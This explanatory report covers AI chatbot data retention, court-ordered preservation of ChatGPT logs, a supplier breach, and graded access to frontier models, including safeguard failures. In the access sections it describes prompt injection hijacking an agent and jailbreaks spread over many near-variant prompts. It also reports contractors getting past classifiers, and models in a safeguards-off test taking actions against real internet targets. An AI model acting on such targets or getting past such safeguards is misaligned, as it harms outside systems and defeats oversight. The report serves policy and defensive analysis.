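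Closing accounts also becomes difficult. Meta can limit how often people use the service because each anonymous credential works only a certain number of times, but the credential doesn't reveal who sent a dangerous request. The server also handles every request separately, so a classifier can check only the conversation the phone sends with a request and can't connect that request with a suspicious one from the week before.

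As a compromise, the enclave could report an account after several serious alarms while keeping all other conversations secret. If the reporting rule were part of the published software, users could check what would trigger a report. But the enclave would have to identify the account it was serving and store a record of earlier alarms, which Apple's, Google's and Meta's designs deliberately avoid.

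Users would also need to know what the classifier screens for. Meta publishes the fingerprints of its models but keeps the models private, so an outside researcher couldn't tell whether a classifier was screening for weapons or political opinions. Publishing the classifier would let researchers check, but it would also help people find wordings that it misses. Giving an independent auditor access to the classifier could be a reasonable compromise.

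Complete privacy for users' prompts poses little risk when a system summarises family messages, because such a system gives little help to someone building a weapon. The risk is much greater with a frontier model that has dangerous scientific knowledge. Anthropic already limits agreements not to store customers' conversations, and that policy would be hard to combine with a service whose prompts Anthropic could never read.

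Hiding the weights doesn't cause the same conflict, because a developer can keep them inside enclaves, out of reach of its own engineers, and still let a small safety team review suspicious prompts. For its most dangerous models, it could therefore protect the weights first and decide later whether to hide prompts too.

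## User conversations: storage, legal demands and breaches

The private clouds built by Apple, Google and Meta discard a conversation after answering, but most chatbot services keep it. The user may want to return to it later, the company may want to train on it, and safety staff may need it to investigate a dangerous request. But a thief can steal a stored conversation, and a court can demand it.

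### What the companies keep

OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) sets out how long the company keeps consumer and business data. On ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, a conversation stays in the account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then removes it from the account immediately and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise decide how long to keep their staff's chats. Developers can connect their own software to OpenAI's models through its API. OpenAI removes their prompts and the models' answers from its logs after 30 days, or never logs them if the developer has zero data retention.

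Anthropic and Google also treat consumers and businesses differently. Under terms introduced in 2025, consumers choose whether Anthropic may use their chats to train new models. If they agree, Anthropic may keep the chats for up to five years. Under Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini app, Google kept chats for 18 months by default, and users could shorten or lengthen that period. If users turned off the saving of their activity, Google still stored their chats for up to 72 hours.

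| Account | How long the company keeps a conversation | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | User's choice |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As long as the customer chooses, then up to 30 days | Not by default |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in logs | Not by default |
| OpenAI API with zero data retention | Not stored, except for some flagged images | Not by default |
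| Claude consumer plans (2025 terms) | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | User's choice |
| Claude's most capable models, business customers | At least 30 days by default | Only with permission |
| Gemini app (2025 terms) | 18 months by default, or up to three years if a reviewer has read it | User's choice |
| Gemini API, paid (2025 terms) | 55 days, to detect abuse | No |

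Nearly all of these retention periods have exceptions for legal duties and safety investigations. Zero data retention also has exceptions. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so even under this policy OpenAI keeps images flagged as such for manual review, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

The companies also differ in which staff may read a chat. Google separates a sample of consumer conversations from users' accounts before its reviewers read them, and it advises people not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. OpenAI said in August 2025 that a small team reviews chats in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone, and may contact the police. Anthropic says that, by default, no employee can read business customers' stored conversations with its most capable models. A few approved reviewers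 can open one if, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and they can't alter the log that records each access (Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*).

Access controls enforce these rules. Encryption plays a smaller part because the company normally holds the keys. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists AES-256 for stored business data and TLS for data in transit, which protect the data against outsiders. Enterprise customers can control their own keys, which lets them cut off access to the stored data later.

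### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on millions of the paper's articles, and other publishers followed. The publishers wanted to search old ChatGPT conversations for evidence that it repeated their articles to users, but OpenAI was deleting some of these conversations every day.

In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI save conversations containing their content. OpenAI replied that it had no technical means of saving only those conversations. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (quoted in the publishers' joint filing, News Plaintiffs, 2026). The order therefore also covered deleted conversations that had nothing to do with news articles, such as those about illnesses and divorces.

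The order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero data retention. Judge Wang confirmed two weeks later that it didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objections because OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings, according to the Ars Technica report *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. The agreement did allow this, but a user who presses "delete" probably isn't thinking of an exception in the terms of service, and the people affected had no practical way to contest the order themselves.

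OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The company said it would continue to store some user data from April to September, but none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The period probably begins before the order because chats deleted in mid-April were still within the 30-day window before permanent deletion when the order arrived. OpenAI gave no date for destroying this data. Only a small, audited legal and security team can access it.

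Accounts differ on what the publishers may see. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it wouldn't hand the saved data to the Times or the court "at this time", but Ars Technica's *OpenAI no longer forced to save deleted chats* reported that the publishers would still have access to it. Even after the change in September, OpenAI would also keep saving deleted chats from certain accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had flagged.

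### Twenty million conversations as evidence

The publishers also demanded chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the Times asked for 1.4 billion of them in May 2025. The publishers later sought 120 million and agreed to begin with 20 million. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at tens of billions, so 20 million is at most about one chat in a thousand.

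According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample consisted of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats. It therefore came mostly from people who had not deleted their history, and did not include the deleted chats from 2025 that had caused the earlier dispute.

OpenAI offered to search for conversations involving the publishers' work and produce only those. Judge Wang refused, and Judge Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, rejecting the argument that handing over the whole sample of 20 million conversations would invade users' privacy (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). The irrelevant chats are useful because they help show how often ChatGPT repeats articles. If 2,000 conversations in the sample do so, the rate is one in 10,000, which the publishers couldn't work out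 from those 2,000 alone. A court can reduce the harm to privacy by restricting who sees the material, and OpenAI says its controls keep the Times from copying or printing anything not directly relevant.

Removing personal details from the chats proved difficult. In December 2025 OpenAI delivered the sample after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation. Judge Wang called the result unusable, and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. Removing only names and addresses can leave a user identifiable, such as one who mentions being the only vet in a small town, but removing every revealing detail may also remove the evidence.

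Judge Wang later ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it had a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). Anthropic has faced similar demands and, according to OpenAI, was willing to produce five million conversations in a separate lawsuit.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI could search its logs all along and already held 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. They also allege that it kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order and so had to replace more than a million conversations chosen for the sample. OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*).

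The dispute about searching also matters to users, because if OpenAI could have picked out the relevant chats in early 2025, the court might have been able to write a much narrower order that let everyone else's chats be deleted. In early November 2026, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the copyright case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

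### The Mixpanel breach

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company in San Francisco, to measure how people used the website for its API. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel through phishing by text message (smishing). Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* says the company detected the campaign on 8 November. Mixpanel learned the next day that the attacker had exported customer data, and it gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI API Users Hit With Third-Party Security Breach*). In the 16 days between, OpenAI could not tell its users exactly what the attacker had taken.

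| Exposed | Not exposed |
|---|---|
| Name on the API account | Chats, prompts and answers |
| Email address | Passwords and API keys |
| Approximate location (city, state, country) | Payment details |
| Operating system and browser | Government identity documents |
| Websites that had referred the user | Records of API usage |

OpenAI first said that the breach had not affected ChatGPT users, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI apologizes for big Mixpanel data breach that exposed emails and more*. In its current notice, OpenAI says that Mixpanel's records may also have included details of some ChatGPT users, because they had sent a request to the help centre or logged in to the API website. The correction affected a limited number of people, but it suggests that OpenAI did not at first know everyone whose data its supplier held.

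The exposed details are far less sensitive than a conversation. A criminal would mainly use them for phishing. An email that addresses a developer by name and mentions their OpenAI account looks more convincing, and a developer who falls for it may give away an API key. The criminal could then run up charges or misuse the model in the developer's name.

OpenAI could have limited what this breach exposed by sending Mixpanel less data. Counting how many developers open a page doesn't require their names or email addresses, and a random number for each account would have been enough for most purposes. Stronger encryption at OpenAI would not have prevented the breach, since the attacker never entered its systems. Encryption at Mixpanel might not have helped either, because an analytics company has to read data to analyse it, and the attacker had got into an environment where the data was readable.

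OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel in its live services. eWeek's *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* reports that Mixpanel has more than 11,000 corporate customers, which helps explain why a criminal might target Mixpanel rather than a single customer.

### Thirty days for the most capable models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began to require that all prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time, be stored for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that the rule overrode existing zero data retention agreements. The rule made no difference to consumers, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

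Anthropic's reason was that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Its example is an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation had a 1 in 500 chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be about 86%. A system that stores a month of traffic can find 1,000 near-copies from one account, which a filter that examines each request separately and keeps no record cannot do.

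Larger operations are harder still to recognise from single requests. A spy who breaks into a company might ask the model to explain an error message on Monday and to tidy up a script on Thursday, but either request could come from an ordinary programmer. If someone steals a bank's login and uses the account to probe other companies' networks at night, the activity is suspicious only to someone who knows how the bank normally uses the account.

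This is a strong argument for keeping some history, but not for choosing 30 days in particular. A patient attacker can spread the work over several months. A longer period would catch more of these attackers but also put more innocent users' conversations at risk. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for longer, so the 30-day period limits how far back it can look when the first warning comes, but not how long an investigation can last.

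### Why customers objected

Many companies wanted the models but could not easily accept having their data stored. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of them, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). Customers gave Anthropic mostly practical reasons for objecting. A company that lets a new supplier store its clients' data may have to notify every client and amend its contracts. Some businesses also work under rules about who may see legally privileged papers, unpublished financial information or drug safety reports, and these rules would usually exclude Anthropic's reviewers.

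Customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, AWS, had to agree to share data with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention* documentation. A launch notice quoted on the forum Hacker News warned that this data would leave AWS's security boundary. Anthropic now says the data stays in AWS.

OpenAI made use of the discontent on 19 August, when it promised to keep offering zero data retention for its frontier models and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across requests without letting its staff read them. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers (Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*).

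| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses |
| Who looks for misuse | Automated systems | Automated systems |
| Who receives the details of an alert | The customer | The customer |
| What the developer's staff receive | The type of misuse and its severity | No human review by Anthropic required |
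| Status when announced | In testing with early customers | Release in phases from autumn 2026 |

Under both designs, the customer keeps the conversations instead of the developer, so neither is literally zero data retention. This is an improvement for a bank, because it already stores similar records under its own rules. Neither company explained in its announcement how it would stop its staff from reading conversations while the automated system has them in readable form. A hardware enclave could prevent that if outsiders could check the software inside it.

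Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, such as a bank that would want to act on a warning about a stolen login or a rogue employee. But if a front company bought access to build cyberweapons, the warning would go to the people building them. OpenAI would at least learn the category and severity and could close the account. When Anthropic announced its own system, it didn't say whether it would receive a similar signal, so the protection may depend heavily on how carefully it selects eligible customers. Separate storage could also make it harder to spot an attack spread across several companies' accounts, a concern that was part of Anthropic's case for retention.

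Until the new system is ready, eligible customers may use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes this arrangement as temporary and revocable. Filters still check each request as it arrives, but for these customers Anthropic is doing without the history that it called necessary in June, and is doing so with newer models. It may have concluded that vetted companies pose little risk, that it would otherwise lose them to OpenAI, or both.

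Ordinary users have not gained a comparable choice. OpenAI's scheme excludes consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. A company has more reason to keep records of consumers, who can sign up with an email address, than of a bank it has vetted, but this leaves consumers with the weakest terms when they are also the least able to negotiate.

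### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who watches a network, such as an internet provider or the operator of a café's wireless connection, can't read a conversation protected by TLS, but can see how much data passes and when. Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time as the model generates it, so the sizes and timing of these pieces depend partly on the text.

Whisper Leak, a November 2025 paper from Microsoft researchers, reported that a trained program could often use the size and timing of encrypted traffic to tell whether a conversation was about a particular sensitive subject. The program could not recover the conversation, but identifying the subject is enough to endanger someone in a country where the police look for people asking about protests or banned religions.

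OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI responded by changing their services. OpenAI and Microsoft now add a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of an answer, which makes it harder to infer the content from the size. Microsoft judged that this made the attack impractical against its own service. Sending words in larger groups also helps, but makes the answer appear less smoothly. An observer who has already recorded the traffic still has that record even if the provider deletes its own, and might be able to decrypt it one day.

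### Where deletion is the only protection

Encryption has the same limits for conversations as for weights. It also cannot protect conversations when a court orders the key holder to decrypt them.

| Threat | What encryption does | What deleting or not collecting does |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen disk or backup | Makes the data unreadable without the key | Leaves less to steal |
| Stolen or misused staff login | Little, because the system decrypts for that login | Leaves less to read |
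| Court order to the developer | Nothing if the developer has the key | Leaves nothing to produce, if the data was gone before the duty to keep it arose |
| Breach at a supplier | Little if the supplier works with readable data | Protects whatever the supplier never received |
| Observer on the network | Hides the words, but not their size and timing | Nothing |

When customers hold the encryption keys, the developer can't produce readable chats by itself. A court can order the customer to produce them instead, which will often be fairer because the customer knows what the conversations contain and can argue about their relevance. Consumers can rarely hold their own keys.

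Deleting old conversations reduces how much a thief or a court can obtain. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years and deleted nothing has about 1,100 days of conversations in the account, and a thief who gets into it can read all of them. If the service kept only the last 30 days, a thief or a court would get less than 3% of that history. The user would lose the rest too, so many people would refuse such a limit for their whole account but might accept it for medical or legal questions.

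Deletion also has to include every copy. Backups, safety logs and suppliers' records can remain after a chat disappears from the user's screen, and a promise not to store prompts may not cover data about them, such as when and from where a customer sent a request. Willing advises companies to ask about each of these separately before relying on a "zero retention" claim.

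## Who may use the most capable models

The developer of a model that can find unknown software flaws or help design a virus has to decide who may become a customer. A hospital's security team and a gang planning to attack the hospital may send the same request, and a filter that checks only the request often can't tell them apart. Developers have therefore begun to check the customer as well.

### From open sale to invitation

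Graded access has roughly four levels. At the first, open sale, anyone with an email address and a means of payment can use the model, with every safeguard on. The second adds an identity check that ties the account to a real person or company. This makes it harder for someone the developer has banned to sign up again under another address, but it doesn't show what the person intends. At the third level, the developer vets an organisation and exempts it from some of the classifiers that screen requests and answers. At the fourth, the developer picks the customers itself.

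In October 2024, Anthropic planned to relax safeguards for a partner only after assessing how trustworthy the partner was and how beneficial its project would be. By May 2025, it had a system for exempting organisations with which it already had a relationship. Its staff manually check that each organisation is legitimate, protects its own systems and has followed Anthropic's rules. An exemption covers only certain classifier actions. Monitoring continues, and Anthropic can turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse.

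The security check is needed because an exemption belongs to an account, so a thief who steals a vaccine laboratory's login also gets its exemption. An outsider might also hijack a laboratory's AI agent by hiding instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get serious help with a biological weapon this way, according to ai.rud.is. Its main argument is that anyone who could hijack agents reliably would already be doing it at scale to get free computing, and nobody seems to have managed it. That is reasonable evidence about today's attackers, but it would no longer be convincing once someone succeeded.

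### One model under two sets of rules

In April 2026 Anthropic finished a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company decided not to sell it generally. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that allowed only cybersecurity work.

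Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction, as a footnote in the system card states. The policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company made its most consequential decision about access voluntarily and could have reversed it without breaking any commitment.

On 9 June Anthropic released the next model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on open sale, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that both have the same underlying model and price. They differ in their classifiers and in who may sign up.

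| Access | Who gets it | Cybersecurity classifiers | Biology and chemistry classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anyone | On | On |
| Mythos 5 for cyber defence | Glasswing partners | Off | On |
| Biology programme, planned at launch | A small number of researchers | On | Off |

When a programmer asks Fable 5 to look for exploitable flaws in software, a classifier detects the subject and Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead. The programmer sees a notice of the switch. If a Glasswing partner sends the same request to Mythos 5, the full model answers. Fable 5 also falls back to Opus 4.8 when a classifier detects a possible attempt to collect answers to train a rival model.

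Falling back to a weaker model disrupts users less than refusing, so Anthropic could make the classifiers broad. It reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback, but the rate varied widely between users. A novelist might never see the fallback notice, but at launch Opus 4.8 answered most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist who paid for Fable 5 often got the older model.

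Anthropic's caution about biology came partly from a test in which Mythos 5 had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus is a simple one that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Mythos 5 did better than specialised protein models without being trained for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later version of the classifier, which stops many fewer harmless requests and still generally catches dual-use research.

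The separation between the two products is only as strong as Fable 5's classifiers. Someone who found a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably gets past the safeguards, would have much of what a Glasswing partner has, without an invitation. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company released Fable 5 when it did because it was confident in the safeguards (Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026)).

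The test results partly justify that confidence. Outside hackers working for rewards found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Another tester sent single requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first attempt. thezvi observes that AISI seems much better at finding jailbreaks than Anthropic's other testers, and doubts that AISI is anywhere near the limit of what is possible. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible. It aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely, and it stores conversations for 30 days partly for this purpose.

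Vetting the customer doesn't restrain the model either. In July 2026 AISI, a highly trustworthy user, ran several models with safeguards off and deliberately gave them internet access. It repeated one test 122 times. In ten of these runs, a model took action against real internet targets, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, according to ai.rud.is. An exemption for a highly capable agent therefore needs limits on what the agent can reach, however carefully the developer has checked the user.

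### OpenAI's approach to cyber defenders

OpenAI relies more on identity checks. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people who do security work verify their identity to get fuller help from its models. Companies can request access for a whole team.

A freelance tester who looks after the websites of a few small charities is unlikely to be invited to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but can show an identity document to pass OpenAI's check. A criminal can have a genuine identity document too. The check mainly deters people who fear being traced, so OpenAI has to rely more on noticing misuse afterwards. Anthropic's partners have reputations and contracts to lose, but there are far fewer of them, and most organisations with software to defend are not included.

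The two approaches may be converging. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it planned a trusted access programme that cybersecurity organisations could apply to join. It has also continued to pair an open model with a restricted one, with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Two failures among contractors

Workers hired by data-labelling companies use Anthropic's models, though they are neither customers nor employees of Anthropic. They compare the models' answers and try to provoke bad ones, and Anthropic uses the results to improve its models. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed two failures involving these contractors.

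In the first, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model directly. They then used models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview without classifiers to block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, contained the access within 90 minutes and fixed the flaw the same day. The Next Web reports that nobody took model weights or reached customer data or the company's core networks.

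Ninety minutes is a fast response, but that time is measured from the tip. Until then, people without an invitation had been using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell, and the company's own monitoring had apparently not noticed. thezvi doubts the contractors used the model for biological weapons, and would be much more worried if someone had used its answers to train another model.

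The second failure was much larger. In May 2025, Anthropic first released a model with blocking classifiers against biological weapons, but those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its contractor platforms until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access during that time, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating fixed answers. The labelling companies, not Anthropic, had vetted them, and many of these companies could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about.

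The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers received no warnings.

Afterwards, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search the stored conversations for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Origin of the transcripts | Marked high risk | Read by staff |
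|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
| Contractors' deliberate safety tests | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other contractor work | 62 | 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and making a weapon takes long, repeated help.

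This is somewhat reassuring, but no person read anything that Sonnet 5 missed. The safety tests are the weakest part of the review, because a tester's questions about weapons look much like questions from someone who wants a weapon. If five of the 378 transcripts had contained real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had about a two-in-three chance of missing all five. thezvi also questions the argument from short conversations, because a group stuck on one step might need only one good answer.

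The discovery led Anthropic to correct an earlier safety rating. In February 2026 it had rated the risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe with known types of chemical or biological weapon as "very low", and the system card for Mythos Preview repeated that judgement on 7 April. The August report changes the February rating to "low". The February assessment had not considered the contractor platforms. In August Anthropic also raised its rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but because of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

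How long the gap lasted matters more than a one-step change in a rating. thezvi is most troubled that such mistakes persist for so long and at such scale, and suspects that many people who claim to have beaten the classifiers found a route that had none. Anthropic similarly sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

A developer could catch such failures with little effort by sending a harmless test request, designed to trigger the classifier, through every route to its models each day. If the request got an ordinary answer, staff would know within a day that the filter was off. Developers could also control logging separately from blocking, so that even exempt traffic would leave a record. According to The Next Web, Anthropic published the failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps, but no rival has disclosed anything comparable about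 its own safeguards.

### The government as gatekeeper

Until June 2026, American developers mostly decided for themselves who could use their most capable models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that asks them to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The order also creates a clearinghouse in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can cooperate on software flaws. Both parts are voluntary. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, and Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have created one without statutory support.

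On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access to both models for 19 days and restored it on 1 July.

A ban aimed at foreigners is hard to apply to a product sold to the public. An email address doesn't show a customer's nationality, and US export rules can treat access by a foreign national inside the United States as an export. This may be why Anthropic suspended the models altogether. Stricter identity checks might have let it keep serving some verified customers. The suspension also ended access to Mythos 5 for the cyber defenders for whom Anthropic had lifted the safeguards.

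Next, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The company accepted this as the best way to reach a wider release, but objected to making such vetting the normal long-term procedure.

Critics say the voluntary scheme is compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it involuntary preapproval, a view its author first put forward when Trump signed the order, and treats both cases as confirmation. Before OpenAI's announcement, Axios' *AI+ Government* had called the administration's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy" without clear rules. The administration reportedly settled the details of its framework in early August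 but kept the text private (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to the text, and whether developers could share covered models with other governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* goes further and suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over military uses of Claude. The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later makes that explanation less convincing, since OpenAI had to accept a government limit too. But without published rules, outsiders can't check whether the government treated the two companies alike.

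Some critics oppose government vetting even with clear rules. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that licensing can protect established companies from new ones, because established companies can better afford the process. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that an administration could use its power over a company's revenue as political leverage, first to demand safety improvements and later to demand control over what the model may output.

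A government could answer the second worry by publishing its criteria, giving reasons for each refusal and letting a court review them, though the current system doesn't do this. Anthropic, the first company to lose a model this way, objects to the method but still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, according to Transformer. The case for some public role is also stronger than the critics allow, because otherwise a company would judge the danger of its own product while losing money every day it waits.

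### Open-weight models and the case against restriction

Critics of restricted access also argue that the restrictions, if they work, leave the most powerful tools with a few companies and the organisations those companies or their governments favour. They add that the restrictions will achieve little if open-weight models, which anyone can download, soon become as capable.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) develops the first argument from the perspective of poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters. Most other countries can't train a frontier model, so they must either adapt an open-weight model or send their data to a foreign provider. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions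 without a good alternative deepen this dependence and drive users to unsupervised services.

Gomes's evidence for that last step is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past US export controls in about eight months, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that staff were using AI tools their organisations had banned. These examples show that people evade bans when they want something badly enough, but not that people who couldn't get Mythos 5 found something equally dangerous elsewhere. The events of June support the point about dependence better, since one decision in Washington cut foreign customers off from a model they had just started using.

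Anthropic can partly answer this complaint, because it restricts certain uses more than the model as a whole. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which performed essentially as well as Mythos 5 in the more than 95% of sessions without a fallback. The selected partners' advantage is therefore mostly confined to cybersecurity and biology. But a small country's hospitals or electricity grid may need the best model for cybersecurity in particular. Open applications with published criteria would answer the complaint better than a list of partners chosen by Anthropic in consultation with the US government.

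How much it helps to restrict the most capable models depends on how soon open models catch up. ai.rud.is offers the opinion, without test results, that open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 are already as capable as Mythos 5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the gap between open and closed models at less than a year, which gives defenders limited time to repair their software. Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web, but the restriction will have helped little if repairs take longer than open models take to catch up.

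Evidence from actual misuse is ambiguous. Almost none of the cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) involved a Fable or Mythos model. The restrictions and classifiers may have kept attackers out. Attackers may also have managed well enough with weaker models, or Anthropic may not have caught those who used the stronger ones.

Governments have few ways to restrict open-weight models as well, though doing so would seem the obvious way to preserve the lead. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a developer has published the weights, export controls can work only at particular chokepoints. A series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models, according to Thorlin (2026) in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*. American rules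 also have limited reach over developers in other countries.

Gomes would rather place the controls in the chips. A chip could record large training runs, prove what software it was running, and limit the computing power available to anyone who refused these checks. An international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. The system could preserve open access while making some misuse harder. However, Gomes concedes that existing chips lack the necessary features and that the monitoring raises civil liberties problems. The system would also do little about small models that run on an ordinary computer.

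The same paper includes a less ambitious option that is closer to graded access. It would restrict the most dangerous abilities but offer supervised cloud services at subsidised prices, so that more users stay on services where someone can notice misuse. Developers already have the classifiers, vetting procedures and monitoring for this, but they would need to add affordable prices and a fair way for foreign organisations to apply. A hospital outside the United States would still have to accept that the US government could cut off its access, as it did in June.

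## Copying a model's abilities through its outputs

Someone can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by collecting enough of its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation. Two-party control and weight enclaves can't prevent it while the developer sells access, because the weights never have to leave the server.

### Training on another model's answers

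In distillation, a stronger "teacher" model answers a large set of prompts, and a developer trains a "student" model on those answers. Training adjusts the student's weights so that the teacher's answer to each prompt becomes slightly more probable. After many thousands of examples, the student tends to answer new prompts much as the teacher would. The teacher can also score several answers that the student writes, and training then makes the student more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

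Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when it is done covertly, on an industrial scale and without the original developer's permission.

Distilling a model, which means training another model on its outputs, usually produces a less capable imitation, whereas stealing the weights gives the thief the model itself. A distiller also needs a decent model to start from and chips to train it on. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that distillers can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models but can sell similar ones more cheaply, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

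The student can still learn more than the collected answers cover. Anthropic found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over. But the teacher's filters stay on its developer's servers, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of defences against distillation, reports that students often lose the teacher's safety training as well. So a developer that blocks every dangerous question may still be helping someone build a dangerous model.

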